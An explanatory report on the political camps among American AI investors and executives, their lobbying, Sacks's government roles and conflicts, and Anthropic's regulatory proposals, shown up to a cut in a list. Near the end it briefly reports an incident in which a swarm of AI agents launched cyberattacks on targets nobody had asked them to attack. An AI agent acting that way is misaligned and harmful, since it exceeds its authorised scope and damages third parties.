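# Political factions among Silicon Valley's AI investors and executives, and their competition for US government contracts

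## Who are the main camps in the AI industry's politics?

The people who finance and run the American AI industry disagree about how fast to build the technology, who should regulate it and what the military may do with it. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, they have organised politically around these disagreements. Investors and companies fund election campaigns, some of their colleagues have taken jobs in the White House, and many of the same firms compete for federal contracts. Outside the industry, populists on the right and left oppose much of its agenda, for reasons that only partly overlap.

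Four kinds of business take part in the AI industry's politics. Investors, chiefly venture capital firms such as Andreessen Horowitz (often written a16z), buy shares in young companies and profit when a few of them grow very large. Frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at the time, and sell access to them. Chip makers, above all Nvidia, sell the processors used to train and run models. Defence-technology firms such as Palantir sell software and weapons to the military. Some companies do several of these things. Google, for example, trains frontier models, designs chips and rents out computing power.

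Developers also differ in whether they release their models' trained parameters. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, but OpenAI and Anthropic keep the parameters of their best models private.

Much of the dispute concerns state law. Congress has passed no general AI statute, so states have written their own, and a large part of the industry wants preemption, a federal law or order that overrides state laws on the same subject. To get it, companies and investors use super PACs, US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. The best known is Leading the Future, whose largest donors are the two founders of Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, with his wife Anna, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026). An offshoot, Build American AI, buys advertisements calling for federal regulation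 in place of state regulation, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025).

Five groupings cover most of the people in these disputes.

| Camp | What it believes about advanced AI | What it wants from government | Leading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tech Right | AI will bring abundance; delay costs more than the risks and helps China | Little regulation, preemption of state laws, fast construction of data centres | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, David Sacks |
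| Safety-oriented labs | Advanced AI could cause catastrophe | Binding rules for frontier labs | Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei |
| Companies between them | No common doctrine; several leaders acknowledge grave risks and keep building | Varies with the company; Nvidia wants freedom to sell chips abroad | OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia |
| MAGA populists | AI threatens jobs, children and communities, and gives a small elite too much power | Limits on children's use of chatbots, curbs on data centres, room for states to legislate | Steve Bannon, Josh Hawley, Marjorie Taylor Greene |
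| Left-wing AI populists | The danger lies in who controls AI | Data centre moratoriums, antitrust action, public ownership | Guardrails Alliance, Tomorrow Together |

### The industry's own camps

The Tech Right consists of technology investors and executives who back Donald Trump and want fast AI development with little regulation. They believe in accelerationism, the view that developers should build AI as fast as possible because delay would do more harm than the risks. In *A guide to the AI tribes*, Justen traces this view to effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement that appeared in late 2022 with a grand theory about intelligence spreading through the universe. Andreessen popularised a milder version in his 2023 "Techno-Optimist Manifesto". Fewer people now call themselves e/acc, but the Tech Right adopted the movement's outlook as parts of Silicon Valley moved towards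 Trump.

Accelerationists argue that each year of delay in AI development means cures not found and lives not saved, and that rules give governments a power they may abuse. They also suspect regulatory capture, in which regulation serves some or all of the regulated companies instead of the public. Start-ups and open-source projects may be unable to afford the lawyers and compliance tests that a large lab can. Investors in start-ups have an obvious interest in this last argument, though it could still be correct.

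Nearly everyone on the American right wants to win "the AI race" with China, but Leicht, in *Three Fault Lines in Conservative AI Policy*, distinguishes four meanings of winning. Military victory would come from a government-led project that gives the United States decisive supremacy. Diplomatic victory would come from using the country's technological lead to extract concessions from others. Economic victory means selling as much as possible along the whole AI supply chain, the view Leicht ascribes to Sacks, an investor and Trump's first AI czar (the informal title of the White House official who leads AI policy). Cultural victory means making American models so cheap, or so freely available, that most of the world runs on them, and Leicht mentions Andreessen and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg in this context. So even people who agree about speed can want different outcomes, and exporters' interest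 in high prices conflicts with the low prices needed to spread American models everywhere.

A safety-oriented lab is an AI developer that says advanced AI could cause catastrophe and asks for binding rules. Anthropic is the main example. Seven senior OpenAI employees left to found it in 2021, reportedly because they did not trust OpenAI's leaders to take safety seriously enough. According to Justen, Anthropic's defenders justify building frontier models despite these fears by arguing that only a company at the frontier can do the necessary safety research, pressure rivals by setting higher voluntary standards, and warn governments if something starts to go wrong.

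That answer holds only if Anthropic does more to restrain the AI race than to speed it up, and many people who share its fears doubt that it does. The harshest critics hold views close to those of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned of human extinction for two decades and wants AI development shut down. They see Anthropic as another company advancing a dangerous technology, and as hypocritical. The safety-oriented labs overlap with the wider AI safety movement, but much of the movement would not accept Anthropic as its representative.

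OpenAI, Google and Microsoft fall between the Tech Right and Anthropic. They acknowledged the danger of AI in public but did not back a pause in its development. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. The leaders of the three companies did not sign, according to Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023). Later that year, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, along with Amodei, endorsed a statement from the Center for AI Safety that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

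Meta and Nvidia are in the middle for other reasons. Meta funds its own political committees instead of joining Leading the Future. Gage reports in *The AI Factions* that by September 2026 Meta's network was the industry's largest, at more than $110 million. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shares the Tech Right's optimism and favours letting American firms sell advanced chips to Chinese customers, a position that angers many conservatives who otherwise like AI.

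### The populists

MAGA populists are Trump supporters who distrust large technology companies and oppose much of the Tech Right's programme. They remember what the loss of factories to globalisation did to American towns and expect AI to do the same damage faster. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* also describes a religious strand, influenced by Christian social thought, and a fear that rich technologists will use AI to control ordinary Americans, which Bannon, Trump's former strategist, calls "technofeudalism". Founding Fuel reported that Bannon has also signed an international appeal to pause work on superintelligent AI. The camp's policies are firmest on children's access to chatbots and on data centres. It has less to offer on jobs, its largest worry, because protecting workers from automation would require the kind of intervention in business that Republicans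 usually oppose.

The hostility is personal as well as ideological. At a national conservatism conference in 2025, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller took the microphone and berated a panelist, Palantir's technology chief Shyam Sankar. Miller argued that the AI industry shared almost no ideology with the people in the room, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *MAGA populists call for holy war against Big Tech* (2025).

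It is harder to establish who speaks for these voters. Humans First, a group chaired by Tea Party veteran Amy Kremer, protests against data centres and says it represents the MAGA base. In Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026), sources familiar with the administration denied any alignment with the group, and critics accuse it of being a front for the left. The dispute shows that both sides value the MAGA label, but it is not good evidence of what Trump's voters think.

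The AI populists, on the left, are concerned first with power. According to Gage, they think most people are open to AI but object to the concentration of wealth, corruption and climate damage that come with its present course. They see surveillance, deepfakes and job losses both as harms and as ways to draw people into a larger argument about who owns what. Their main tactic is to campaign for data centre moratoriums, which would slow construction and allow time for legislation. Some also favour a "token tax" on the units of text by which companies meter the use of their models, to force the labs to negotiate. Labour is split on the moratoriums. Teachers' and professors' unions help finance the Guardrails Alliance, while the building trades want the construction jobs.

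Other writers use the name more loosely. Qureshi, introducing an interview with the writer Jasmine Sun in June 2026, applied "AI populists" to anybody who sees AI as the latest case of corporate elites gathering power at everyone else's expense, which would include Bannon. The two populist camps have little in common beyond a shared enemy, but they sometimes agree on particular votes. In July 2025, Bannon and Hawley sided with the senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

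Some people on the left worry about AI without being populists. AI ethics researchers study bias, discrimination and other harms that existing systems cause. Some of them attacked the 2023 pause letter for dwelling on speculative dangers. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas credit this exchange with bringing the tension between "AI Ethics" and "AI Safety" to a wider public. Former officials of the Obama and Biden administrations have set up the American Innovation Policy Forum to define a centre-left position, according to Axios' *Obama-Biden alumni launch AI policy initiative* (2026).

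These camps often use the same words to mean different things, which makes their statements easy to misread. "Safety" means preventing human extinction to the AI safety movement, preventing discrimination to ethics researchers, and protecting children to MAGA populists. The Tech Right tends to interpret it as a cover for regulatory capture. "Democratising AI" can mean free downloads and deregulation when Andreessen Horowitz uses the phrase, while left-wing populists use it to mean public ownership and access.

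### How published guides sort the factions

The people who classify these camps belong to one or have ties to one. Kate Gage directs the Higher Ground Institute, a nonprofit that helps progressive organisations adopt new technology. The progressive venture fund Higher Ground Labs helped to launch the institute, according to Campaigns & Elections' *Progressive Incubator Looks to ‘De-Risk’ New Tech for Campaigns*. Gage's November 2026 edition names six factions: Tech Right, AI Safety, AI Ethics, AI Populists, MAGA Populists and Pragmatists. The American Conservative, a right-wing magazine, classifies only the right, dividing it into sceptics, techno-optimists and a large, persuadable middle. Justen wrote his guide for incoming AI journalists and discloses that his employer, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, receives money from Coefficient Giving, a leading funder of AI safety work.

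The most useful disagreement between the guides is about the middle. The American Conservative puts the overwhelming majority of elected Republicans there, describing them as friendly to business, mostly aligned with the techno-optimists, and willing to make small concessions such as asking data centres to pay more for power. Gage's nearest category is the Pragmatists, who in her account shape the text of bills and stay out of campaigns. Among Republican legislators, the Tech Right and the populists are both minorities competing for the support of colleagues who have not thought very hard about AI. Someone who read only Gage's guide could mistake Republican politics for a contest between those two camps alone.

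On the left, Justen groups the ethics researchers and the broader anti-AI public into a single tribe he calls "Bluesky AI", after the social network. Gage separates the ethics researchers from the AI populists. Her division was the better one by late 2026, because the populists had political committees and a protest movement and the ethics researchers had neither. Gage also objects to sorting super PACs into "pro-innovation" and "pro-safety". The "pro-safety" label covers both a network that Anthropic finances and the Guardrails Alliance, which wants to make the AI industry's money a political liability.

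Gage misclassifies at least one group, the Alliance for a Better Future, which she calls "pro-AI" and lists as a conservative ally of the Tech Right. In its launch statement, published by the Institute for Family Studies as *Pro-Innovation, Pro-Family Organization Launches To Fight for AI Safeguards* (2026), the group described itself as a coalition of parents, technologists and conservatives seeking safeguards for children and workers. The American Conservative includes one of its advisers, Brad Littlejohn, among the sceptics, and he compares unconstrained AI development to a runaway train. Gage has a fair reason to mention the group, since it spent money on Republican Senate candidates, but that doesn't mean it shares Andreessen's goals.

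### People and firms that fit no camp

Elon Musk is the clearest example of someone who is hard to assign to one camp. He helped found OpenAI because he feared Hassabis would create an "AGI dictatorship" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks), and he signed the pause letter in 2023. Yet Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* puts him at the head of the "technofuturist-libertarians", whom this report calls the Tech Right, and he owns a company that competes with the labs he wanted to pause. The same article counts Senator Ted Cruz of Texas among that group's allies in Congress, while The American Conservative cites him as a moderate genuinely trying to balance competing interests.

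OpenAI is also hard to place. Its chief executive endorsed the extinction statement, and its president is among the largest donors to Leading the Future. Its head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, came from the Trump administration, and The American Conservative describes him as probably the techno-optimists' most eloquent spokesman. But in Gage's list, the largest single donor to the Guardrails Alliance as of September 2026 was an OpenAI employee, who gave $200,000. A company that large employs people on most sides of the dispute, so a claim about what OpenAI wants may be true of only part of the company.

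Some issues also divide the camps internally. Sceptics and techno-optimists on the right disagree among themselves about letting the government take shares in AI companies. Sacks and Huang favour selling chips to Chinese customers, while the Hudson Institute and the American Enterprise Institute, both otherwise friendly to AI, oppose it.

The differences among investors may be smaller than they sound. Axios' *Why Silicon Valley doesn't agree on AI's future*, written soon after OpenAI's board fired and rehired Altman in 2023, described a deepening feud between venture capitalists who wanted guardrails and those who wanted none. It also pointed out that, as venture capitalists, the two sides had more similar incentives than the feud implied, and that taking a public stand helps a firm attract founders. Andreessen and Horowitz have since given Leading the Future $25 million each, which is a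 lot to spend if the aim is only marketing. The donations don't show whether they are motivated by conviction or financial interest, because both would lead them to favour the same laws.

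## How did the Tech Right gain power in Washington?

The Tech Right barely existed in 2016. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of the payments company PayPal and the data-analysis firm Palantir, caused a stir in Silicon Valley that year by speaking for Donald Trump at the Republican convention. Marc Andreessen and David Sacks supported Hillary Clinton, according to Mathews's *Silicon Valley is at war with itself over Kamala Harris vs. Trump* (2024).

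Thiel and Sacks met as students at Stanford and later worked with Elon Musk at PayPal. After eBay bought the company for $1.5 billion in 2002, the three men invested in one another's ventures, according to The New York Times' *Silicon Valley’s Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025). Sacks helped fund Musk's rocket company SpaceX and Thiel's Palantir. Thiel backed Yammer, Sacks's business messaging start-up, which Microsoft bought for $1.2 billion. In 2022 Sacks gave $1 million to a super PAC supporting the Senate campaign of JD Vance, a former venture capitalist who had worked for Thiel.

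A fundraiser that Sacks hosted for Trump at his San Francisco house in June 2024 reportedly raised $12 million. In July Trump chose Vance as his running mate, and Musk, Andreessen and Ben Horowitz declared their support. Andreessen and Horowitz announced theirs in a video published by their firm. Several founders thought this was inappropriate because the firm is so central to the start-up business.

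Only part of Silicon Valley changed sides in 2024. Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings said he was giving $7 million to a PAC supporting Kamala Harris, and the start-up investor Ron Conway endorsed her. Sequoia Capital, one of Andreessen Horowitz's main rivals, stayed neutral and let its partners back whomever they liked. Bradley Tusk, a venture capitalist and former campaign manager, told Mathews that some people in the industry might have supported Trump quietly in earlier elections, but they did so publicly in 2024.

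### Why they turned to Trump

The investors who endorsed Trump objected to the Biden administration's policies on mergers, cryptocurrency, taxes and AI. Venture capitalists care about mergers because they usually make money only when a start-up sells shares to the public or a larger company buys it. Lina Khan, who headed the Federal Trade Commission under Biden, challenged a series of large acquisitions. Microsoft had to fight the government before it could complete its $69 billion purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard. Meanwhile, rising interest rates had brought public share offerings almost to a halt, but the Federal Reserve sets those rates, so part of the investors' grievance had little to do with Biden. Tusk, who planned to donate to Harris, said there had been "a ton of liquidity" under Trump and not under Biden, though he did not think either president necessarily deserved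 the credit or blame.

Many crypto investors blamed their industry's troubles on Gary Gensler, Biden's choice to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission. Sacks had a large financial stake in the dispute. He and Craft Ventures, the firm he started in 2017, sold more than $200 million in crypto positions around the time he entered government. Biden's proposed minimum income tax on billionaires led Andreessen to shift his support to Trump, according to an entry in Kris Yotam's wiki that attributes the claim to The New York Times.

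There is less evidence that AI policy drove the change. Sacks made his donation to Vance's cause before ChatGPT was released, when few politicians had any AI policy to object to. Andreessen published his case against slowing AI on 16 October 2023, two weeks before Biden signed his main executive order on AI. The order may have hardened Andreessen's opposition to Biden, but it cannot have created his views on AI. Mathews's account of the industry's motives, written the month of the endorsements, covers acquisitions, share offerings and crypto but does not mention AI rules.

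Critics point to self-interest. Disconnect, a newsletter hostile to the industry, argues that technology companies learned to present China as a threat to civilisation because doing so protected them from antitrust action and helped them get public money. Merci Grace, a former venture capitalist, wrote that Andreessen and Horowitz had been willing to "trade us away for more money". White House spokesman Kush Desai instead emphasised respect, saying in 2026 that Trump kept an open line to technology leaders whom the Biden administration had harshly criticised.

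Financial interest explains why investors were open to Trump, but not why only some endorsed him. Conway also invests in start-ups and needs buyers for them, but he backed Harris. Personal ties probably account for some of the difference. Sacks, Thiel, Musk and Vance had been one another's business partners, employers or beneficiaries for years before any of them held office.

### The argument for acceleration

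Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" is the group's best-known statement of belief. He begins by saying that people are being lied to when told that technology destroys jobs, widens inequality and threatens the future. In his view, technology and markets together form a "techno-capital machine" that drives growth. He cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that inventors keep about 2% of the value they create, in a passage reproduced by AI for Less Suffering. The other 98% goes to everyone else, so obstructing inventors mostly hurts the public.

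He then applies this to AI. TechRadar quotes him claiming that AI can fix many common causes of death, "from car crashes to pandemics to wartime friendly fire". If so, slowing AI down means more people die, and he calls deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". He also attacks the precautionary principle, the idea that society should hold back a technology until its makers can show it is safe, and blames it for obstructing nuclear power.

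Supporters of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, reach the same conclusion from physics. The movement's best-known founder is Guillaume Verdon, a physicist and former Google engineer who wrote as Beff Jezos. The founders start from the universe's tendency towards greater entropy, or disorder, and from the physicist Jeremy England's theory that life arises because it is good at using up energy. They infer that life serves the universe's purpose by spreading and consuming more energy. They therefore think civilisation should climb the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by the energy they command. They see artificial general intelligence as the quickest way to do so and think governments should not obstruct it.

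404 Media pointed out that Andreessen put "e/acc" in his Twitter handle and linked to two of the movement's anonymous leaders in the manifesto. His argument is better without the physics, because England's theory, if correct, describes what matter tends to do and gives people no reason to want more of it. Even the milder version is ambitious. Jones (2023) quotes Andreessen's belief that the human population could expand to 50 billion and then settle other planets. In *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, Meyer (2023) objected to his presenting such a programme as neither political nor utopian.

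The manifesto's argument is weak mainly because it counts the deaths caused by delay and ignores those that haste might cause. Suppose AI could prevent every death in the world, about 60 million a year. Delaying it by a year would then lead to 60 million deaths. A catastrophe that killed everyone would cause more than 8 billion, so the delay would still save lives on average if it cut the chance of catastrophe by more than about 0.75 percentage points. If AI only ended road deaths, about 1.2 million a year, a cut of about 0.015 percentage points would be enough. People can therefore support slowing down even if they think catastrophe is unlikely, as long as they think the extra time would make it slightly less likely.

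Most e/acc supporters reply that the risk of extinction is negligible, and that many AI systems competing in a free market would contain it better than a regulator could. Sacks and his allies also argue that an American delay would let China take the lead. The point about China is stronger, because a delay that leaves the risk unchanged loses lives for no benefit. Anyone who proposes a pause has to show that it would reduce the risk. But this reply makes the question depend on estimates of risk, and Andreessen cannot call delay murder until he has settled them.

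### Who took office

Trump named Sacks his AI and crypto czar on 5 December 2024 (Lai and Lowenkron, *Trump names David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar*, 2024). Other members and allies of the group followed him into government or onto advisory bodies.

| Person | Business background | Federal role | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Sacks | Craft Ventures | AI and crypto czar | Until March 2026 |
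| David Sacks | Craft Ventures | Co-chair, President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology | From March 2026 |
| Sriram Krishnan | Former Andreessen Horowitz partner | Senior White House policy adviser on AI | Until the end of June 2026 |
| Marc Andreessen | Andreessen Horowitz | Member of the science council | From 2026 |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta | Member of the science council | From 2026 |
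| Jensen Huang | Nvidia | Member of the science council | From 2026 |
| David Friedberg | Investor and podcast host | Member of the science council | From 2026 |

Sacks served as a "special government employee", a status that lets outside experts work for the government for up to 130 days in any 365 while keeping their private jobs. He had asked to stay at Craft, and Trump's team agreed. On 26 March 2026 Sacks said that he had used up his days and would co-chair the science council, as Bose reported for Reuters. The council can only make recommendations, but it covers subjects beyond AI.

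Press accounts of the change conflicted at first. A senior White House adviser said Sacks would keep his czar duties, according to Fox Business' *Trump names David Sacks co-chair of tech advisory council*. But an administration official told The Daily Signal that Sacks would no longer be czar, and later events support that account. The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026) dates the appointment of the council's first members to 25 March, the day before Sacks spoke.

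Krishnan helped shape the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. He announced his departure without giving a reason, but said he wanted to help with the large challenges AI poses for the country, according to South China Morning Post's *Trump AI policy adviser Sriram Krishnan to leave position* (2026). *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Krishnan planned to start an outside institution for AI policy.

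By July 2026 the two best-known members of the group had left their White House jobs. That September Trump said he would appoint a new AI czar, and press reports mentioned Chamath Palihapitiya, an investor and friend of Sacks, as a candidate. On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", according to NPR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). Clayton had rejected calls for a pause in AI development. He doesn't come from venture capital, but two members of the force have Silicon Valley backgrounds. Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office, was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, was an executive at Uber.

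### The podcast and the forum

Sacks kept much of his influence after leaving. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) describes him as a powerful outside adviser with direct access to the president, and attributes part of the group's reach to "All-In", the podcast he has hosted since 2020 with Friedberg, Palihapitiya and Jason Calacanis. The podcast gets about six million downloads a month and has given the administration a friendly audience. In 2025 the hosts interviewed four cabinet secretaries and released a video of Trump showing them around the Oval Office.

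The podcast also carries the group's opinions to its allies. In September 2026, after a former Anthropic researcher's warnings spread through Washington, the hosts spent much of an episode portraying the reaction as an organised campaign by "doomers". Three days later Huang interrupted his interview at the All-In Summit to take a call from Trump, who told a cheering audience that fears of an AI catastrophe were a "hoax". Sacks told CBS News that the public's fear of AI was turning into a panic (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). The hosts don't agree on everything, and Calacanis often criticises Trump on Iran and inflation.

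Sacks's public and private roles overlapped most at a Washington summit in July 2025, where Trump presented the AI Action Plan. Sacks first planned for the "All-In" podcast to host the event alone. Under a proposal seen by The New York Times, sponsors would pay the podcast $1 million each for access to a private reception and other events. Two people with knowledge of the matter told the newspaper that Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, insisted on a second host because she did not want the administration to appear to endorse the "All-In" brand. Sacks then recruited the organisers of the Hill and Valley Forum, an annual conference for technology executives and government officials, as co-hosts.

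Visa and the New York Stock Exchange sponsored the summit for undisclosed sums. Sacks's spokeswoman, Jessica Hoffman, said that the reception never took place and that "All-In" lost money on the event. The podcast's business still grew while Sacks was in government. The New York Times estimated that ticket sales for its annual Los Angeles conference rose from about $15 million in 2024 to $21 million in 2025. Hoffman said Sacks had given up revenue related to AI and crypto, such as sponsorships, but could still share in ticket sales and in sales of the podcast's $1,200 tequila.

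### Sacks's investments and waivers

The New York Times analyzed Sacks's financial disclosures and reported on 30 November 2025 that he held, directly or through Craft, 708 technology investments, including at least 449 in companies with ties to AI. His filings listed only 11 of the 449 as AI interests. They listed the other 438 as software or hardware companies, although those companies advertised AI products or services. Forty-one of the 449 had "AI" in their names. Sacks also kept 20 crypto investments.

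A federal criminal law bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances unless they get a waiver. The White House gave Sacks two waivers in March 2025, one for AI and one for crypto. It said he had sold or was selling most of his assets in both fields, including shares in Meta, Amazon and Musk's company xAI, and that the rest were "not so substantial" as to influence his work. It also said he had sold or begun selling more than 99% of the holdings that might raise a conflict.

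That figure and the newspaper's count of 449 can both be accurate, because the White House counted only holdings it thought might raise a conflict, while The New York Times counted every company that marketed itself as doing AI. The newspaper's definition was broad, since a great many software companies did that by late 2025. But the White House counted too narrowly to be reassuring, because it acknowledged in one waiver that many of the software companies would probably use AI in their main business in future. Neither figure shows how much money was at stake, because the public filings leave out the value of the remaining investments and the dates of the sales.

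The clearest case with a known dollar value concerns crypto. Craft owned 7.8% of BitGo, a stake worth more than $130 million at the company's 2023 valuation. BitGo works with issuers of stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies designed to hold a fixed price. Sacks promoted a bill to regulate stablecoins, Congress passed it in July 2025, and BitGo announced that its services fitted the new rules perfectly. Hoffman replied that the law contained no specific benefit for BitGo.

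Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, told NPR in a report republished by The Public's Radio that Sacks had received "sham ethics waivers", comparable to a presidential pardon issued in advance. Public Citizen's *David Sacks' Financial Conflicts Mean He Can No Longer Credibly Serve* called on him to resign. Two months before the investigation appeared, Senator Elizabeth Warren and seven other lawmakers had questioned whether he was still entitled to his special status. In a letter released by Warren's office (2025), they calculated that he would have reached the 130-day limit on 25 July if he had worked every business day since the inauguration. Craft said he was dividing his weeks between Washington and California to stay under the limit. Outsiders could not check whether he had done so because no official count of his days was public.

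Sacks called the article a "hoax" and hired a defamation law firm to write to the newspaper. On his podcast he said that he had sold positions worth hundreds of millions of dollars, which substantially reduced his wealth, and that the Office of Government Ethics had concluded he had no conflicts. The sales plausibly did reduce his wealth, since AI companies were growing quickly at the time. His claim about the ethics office proves less than he suggested, because officials need a waiver only when they have an interest that the law would otherwise forbid.

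Friends and business allies quickly defended Sacks. Gizmodo (2025) collected their posts, in which Andreessen compared him to the capable citizens who once volunteered for government service in moments of danger, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said he was grateful to have him. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, called the report "almost strategic sabotage". These defenders stood to gain from Sacks's policies, and they vouched for his ability without addressing his holdings. Axios reporter Dan Primack made a better argument. He thought the story was a "nothingburger" because Sacks's policies matched his long-held beliefs and almost any active venture capitalist would own companies affected by AI policy. Both points are fair, but the second is also a reason to give the job to someone who is not an active venture capitalist.

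### The alliance with the MAGA populists

At Trump's second inauguration the heads of the largest technology companies stood behind him, and some conservatives hoped for a lasting partnership. Katherine Boyle, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, proposed a "tech–family alliance" in February 2025. She argued that technology could help families by making remote work easier and education cheaper. The Department of Government Efficiency, Musk's project to shrink the federal bureaucracy, seemed to offer something to both technologists and conservatives.

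Ehrett (2026), in *The Tech–Trad Alliance*, declared the partnership between technologists and social conservatives dead. He argued that the two groups hold incompatible ideas of what a human being is, and that the push to accelerate AI made the conflict impossible to ignore. He also complained that technology companies got what they wanted from the administration while religious conservatives watched online gambling spread and access to abortion pills expand.

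Steve Bannon told NPR in December 2025 that he cared less about David Sacks's conflicts of interest than about his judgment, and complained that opening a nail salon on Capitol Hill involved ten times more regulation than building advanced AI. He had recently gone to Trump's Mar-a-Lago club to lobby against Sacks's policies, which included an order against state AI laws. He also feared that Sacks would press for a taxpayer bailout if the AI investment boom collapsed. Sacks had loudly called for government help when Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, but he wrote in November 2025 that there would be no federal bailout for AI.

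Unlike the populists, the Tech Right has no voter base. Leicht argues in *The Devil You Know* that it instead offered Trump expertise, business connections, economic credibility and money, and in exchange received a large say over subjects that few voters cared about. He expected its influence to shrink as more voters came to care about AI. The Tech Right's lack of voters also helps to explain why Sacks attacked AI safety advocates more often than he attacked populists. No Republican senator belonged to the safety movement, so he could attack it without starting a fight inside the party.

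Leicht's forecast had not come true by September 2026, when Basu found that Trump and the investors had grown closer as he lost support elsewhere. This is compatible with Ehrett's obituary, which concerns the investors' relationship with the movement that elected Trump, much of which no longer supports them. The investors now depend on a president who cannot run again, and Leicht thinks any Republican who wants to succeed him may find them a burden in 2028.

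### Arming the state or escaping it

Members of the Tech Right also disagree about the American state. In April 2025 Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, quarrelled with Balaji Srinivasan, a former chief technology officer of the crypto exchange Coinbase, in a private group chat. Srinivasan would not join in the others' hostility to China, and Lonsdale accused him of "insane CCP [Chinese Communist Party] thinking". Before Semafor published its story on the chats, both men said it was only a friendly disagreement.

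Disconnect treats the argument as a sign of a deeper split. Palantir's chief executive Alex Karp, Palmer Luckey of the weapons maker Anduril, and Lonsdale want Silicon Valley to strengthen the American military, and their companies sell to it. Karp argues in his book *The Technological Republic* that the industry made a terrible mistake by focusing on consumer products. Srinivasan instead wants to escape the authority of existing governments. He promotes the "Network State", a plan for new cities outside national control where residents could use cryptocurrency freely and perhaps try risky experiments such as genetic engineering.

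Thiel helped found Palantir in 2003, several years before he put money into seasteading, the attempt to build self-governing communities on platforms in international waters. By 2016 he was backing Trump. Disconnect presents him as switching sides, but his earlier role in Palantir complicates that account. A rich investor can pay for both projects, and Disconnect suggests that one may be insurance against the failure of the other. However, they require different things from Washington. Lonsdale's side needs a large defence budget and officials willing to buy from new suppliers, and he helped find staff for the Trump administration, while Srinivasan moved to Singapore.

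## Do safety-oriented labs want rules that would shut out rivals?

On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI czar, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He held the company mainly responsible for a rush of state AI laws that he said was damaging start-ups. He thought Anthropic was frightening legislators into passing rules that it could afford to follow but smaller competitors could not.

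Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had provoked Sacks the day before with an essay called "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear". Clark compared people watching AI to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, except that this time the light reveals real creatures instead of a pile of clothes. Sacks also accused Anthropic of making "woke AI". That accusation is why the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, soon felt the need to promise that its models were politically unbiased, according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*.

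Amodei answered the charge on 21 October in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He pointed out that SB 53, the California law Anthropic had just backed, exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from its main duties, and said Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that hurting start-ups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers. This last argument is weak, because the start-ups that buy access to Anthropic's models are mostly not the ones that train competing models.

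Reid Hoffman, LinkedIn's co-founder and a major Democratic donor, had called Anthropic "one of the good guys" the day before and praised Microsoft, Google and OpenAI in the same thread. Sacks replied that the endorsement came from a leading funder of "lawfare" against Trump. Neither man discussed what the rules would cost anyone. Hoffman also sat on the board of Microsoft, which agreed a month later to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic.

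### What Anthropic has asked for

Anthropic at first wanted less regulation than legislators proposed. In 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models write safety protocols, keep the ability to shut their models down and pay for yearly outside audits. Anthropic said in July that it would support the bill only with amendments. It wanted lawmakers to drop a planned new regulator and to punish companies for catastrophes they caused, not for poor precautions before any harm occurred. Lawmakers made many of the changes. Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

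Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which Wiener had built around disclosure. It requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state, and it protects whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it, and supported similar laws in New York and Illinois.

In January 2026, Amodei was still asking mainly for transparency rules and limits on chip exports to China, according to Semafor's summary of an essay he published that month. By June he was proposing a system modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with compulsory testing and audits, in which the government would block or reverse the release of models that fell short of high safety standards. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) argued that detailed rules in 2023 and 2024 would probably have imposed pointless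 work while missing the real risks, because nobody knew then what form the dangers would take. He thought Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, had resolved that uncertainty.

In September he added the speed of development to his concerns. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. AI systems had become much better at helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. And in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had launched cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed three steps:

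1. Each frontier lab would give outside evaluators continuing access to its work, much like that of employees. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
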